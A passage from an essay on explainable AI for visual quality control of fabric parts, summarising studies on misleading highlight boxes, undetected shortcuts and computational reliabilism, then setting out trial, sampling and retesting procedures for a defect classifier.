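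What happens when the highlight is wrong is the subject of Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Their participants, from a university pool, searched pictures of chocolate moulds with 81 bars each for a small fault. Before each picture, they read whether an AI considered the mould faulty, and in half of the experiment a red box also marked the supposed fault. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose when it erred. In the second of two experiments, 30 people made these errors:

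| What the simulated AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a faulty mould, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Flagged a faulty mould, box somewhere else | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Passed a faulty mould, no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Flagged a sound mould, box on sound chocolate | 9.5% | 6.7% |

The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Errors almost disappeared when the box was correct and nearly doubled when it was misplaced. The eye-tracking data suggest that misplaced boxes increased errors because participants checked the marked bar, saw nothing wrong and often stopped searching. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 75% with no box.

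Based on the first two rows, the boxes would do more harm than good on flagged faulty moulds only if more than about 55% of them were misplaced. People would probably start ignoring boxes that were wrong so often. Still, a gap mask would be misplaced in the same way if it marked ordinary thread crossings in glass while the real gap was elsewhere, and an engineer can only find out how often this happens by checking masks against outlines.

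When the AI passed a faulty mould, participants overlooked the fault about half the time, with or without the box feature. The feature couldn't help them find these faults because the AI drew no boxes on moulds it passed. Müller and colleagues had considered that the lack of a box might also reassure people and make them more careless. Errors were slightly more common with the feature, which fits this idea but could easily be chance.

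### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Highlights can help with individual parts but still fail to show that the model as a whole uses the wrong cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in models. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model used the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. In a shortcut model, more than 85% of these images switched to the altered class, compared with fewer than 10% in a normal model.

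In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw heat maps, others saw scores for named concepts or the most influential training images, and a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible shortcuts.

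Participants who had not received the warning gave shortcut models a median rating of 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown concept scores rejected the models, with a median rating of 2.

The heat maps also produced false alarms for models that didn't use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On the dog photographs, the scores for the four heat-map methods were between 0.71 and 0.88 for models that used the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for models that didn't. Someone looking at one of these maps could hardly tell whether the model used the tag.

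The concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes only when the researchers included these as concepts to test. When they left these out, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same in normal and shortcut models. An engineer who tests only the gap and fold concepts could similarly miss that the classifier uses chalk marks.

ECLAD has an advantage here because it finds clusters without a list of named concepts, so a chalk mark might get its own cluster. Adebayo and colleagues did not test this kind of method. But someone would still have to recognise the cluster and suspect it, and a shortcut such as slight blur has no outline to recognise. If the new plant doesn't use chalk, the only sign of the problem in its photographs would be gaps that the classifier misses.

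### Explanation or a tested record

Philosophers disagree about whether good results on a labelled test on glass justify believing the network's predictions when nobody can explain how it reaches them.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the position that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time and would do so over an appropriate range of cases, including some that haven't occurred yet. Durán contrasts this with the position that a person is justified only if somebody has shown how the algorithm arrived at the output and the person has reason to accept that account.

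Durán and Formanek's argument for reliabilism in *Grounds for trust* (2018) starts from the fact that nobody can follow every step of a large computer simulation. If justification required this, scientists could never be justified in believing a simulation's results. The same applies to a network with 121 layers. Durán and Formanek instead propose four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

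For inspection, the labelled test serves as validation. Agreement between models is limited evidence, because several networks trained on the same carbon patches may all have learned the same shortcut, in which case they would make the same errors on glass.

A high test score isn't enough for Durán either. His example is a network by Wu and Zhang that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. To rule out overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to about 48%. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. The random-label test couldn't rule out a shortcut anyway, because random labels remove the link between the label and everything in the photograph, so accuracy would fall to chance whatever the network had been using.

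People can object to this classifier without examining the inside of its network. Its only input is a photograph of a face, so any rule it learned must be about photographs of faces. This answers a defender of explanations who says the example supports their side because the classifier seems to use the wrong kind of feature. Durán does acknowledge in a footnote that explanations might show that the network ignored scientifically relevant features. A photograph of fabric is a harder case because it can contain both a real gap and a chalk mark, and knowing the input doesn't settle which one matters.

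For a new material, the dispute is about what counts as a similar case. Durán and Formanek hold that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. Whether glass is similar to carbon depends on what the network responds to. If it responds to dark lines, the colour of the table under the cloth matters a great deal, while the stiffness of the fibre may not matter at all. Without some knowledge of the cues, the reliabilist can't say how far the network's record on carbon applies to other materials and has to test again.

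Explanations also need a track record. Durán and Formanek require reasons to think that the methods used to establish reliability are themselves reliable. A plant could provide these by recording, for each past change of material, whether the masks passed and whether the model later proved valid. The measured rates would replace the invented 90% and 50% in the calculation above, but collecting enough cases would take a long time. If the masks had passed for 4 of 8 invalid models, the 95% confidence interval for that pass rate would still run from 16% to 84%.

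The reliabilist has the better case for a cloth that the plant has tested well, because a miss rate measured on representative parts is enough reason to expect a similar rate next week if nothing changes, even if no one understands the network. Once something does change, knowing which cues the network uses helps the engineer judge which part of the old record still applies and what to test first, but it can't replace the missing measurements.

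The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a paper that applies computational reliabilism to medicine. According to the summary, the standards for acting on an algorithm's output may be stricter than those for believing it, and people should remain involved in the decision. A 98% chance that a panel is sound is enough to believe it is, but may not be enough to justify building it into an aircraft.

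### Relying on predictions by degrees

Before handing inspection over to the classifier, a plant can hold a trial in which the classifier runs on every glass part while inspectors make all the decisions.

The inspectors shouldn't see the predictions during this trial. In the chocolate experiment, people without boxes overlooked 43% of the faults when the AI had labelled the mould okay, but about 32% when it had labelled the mould faulty. Inspectors who know the classifier passed a part may therefore miss the same defects, and the trial would then underestimate the classifier's miss rate.

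Even independent inspectors miss some defects. Suppose they find 80 defective parts, the classifier flags 70 defective parts, and 60 parts are on both lists. The classifier caught 60 of the inspectors' 80, or 75%. If it catches the same share of all defective parts, there are 70/0.75, or about 93, in total. The two lists contain 90 different parts, so both missed about three. But narrow gaps are probably hard for both people and the classifier to detect, in which case the number both missed is higher.

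If the trial goes well, inspectors can stop checking every part and check only flagged parts and a random sample of passed ones. They have to continue the random sampling while the classifier is in use, because checking flagged parts can't reveal new misses. They should also check passed parts on which ECLAD marks a gap, but keep these extra checks separate from the random sample so that they don't distort the estimate.

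The plant also has to limit the classifier to the materials and camera set-ups it has tested. The network can't enforce this limit, so the plant checks the production order. If the order specifies a material, supplier or camera that isn't on the approved list, the part goes to manual inspection whatever the classifier predicts.

Durán and Formanek cite an engineering account of validation that helps in deciding what belongs on the list. It involves checking how accurate a model is against measurements, whether its intended use lies between or beyond the measured conditions, and whether the resulting accuracy is good enough for that use. A plant that has tested carbon weaves of 160 and 240 grams per square metre has some basis for accepting one of 200 grams after a short check. A glass weave would be beyond the range of anything the plant has measured. Even the 200-gram carbon weave may be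 outside that range in another respect, for example if its yarn is glossier than that of the other two.

What to retest after a change depends on what the change can affect. It helps to keep a reference set of real parts, some defective and some sound, as well as their labelled photographs. The following minimum seems reasonable:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Camera, lamp or image software | Photograph the reference parts again and compare the predictions part by part |
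| New supplier of the same weave | Test sound cloth from several rolls for false alarms, then check defects as they occur |
| New fibre or a different weave | Run a full labelled test and return to the trial beside manual inspection |
| Retrained network | Run the new network on labelled photographs of every material still in production |
| New standard for acceptable defects | Label the stored photographs again and recalculate both error rates |

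If the classifier misses 2 of 60 defective reference parts with the old camera and 9 with the new one, the new set-up probably caused the extra misses. The plant can't make this comparison when the cloth itself is new. A new standard is easier to handle because the network's predictions don't change, so the plant can relabel the old photographs instead of taking new ones, unless the new standard covers defects that the old set doesn't contain.

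Some changes are unplanned, such as a lamp fading, a lens collecting dust or a loom drifting out of adjustment. The plant can photograph a few reference parts at the start of every shift, which would reveal a fading lamp or a dirty lens but not a change in the cloth, because the reference parts come from old cloth. To detect changes in the cloth, the plant depends on the random sample of parts the classifier has passed.
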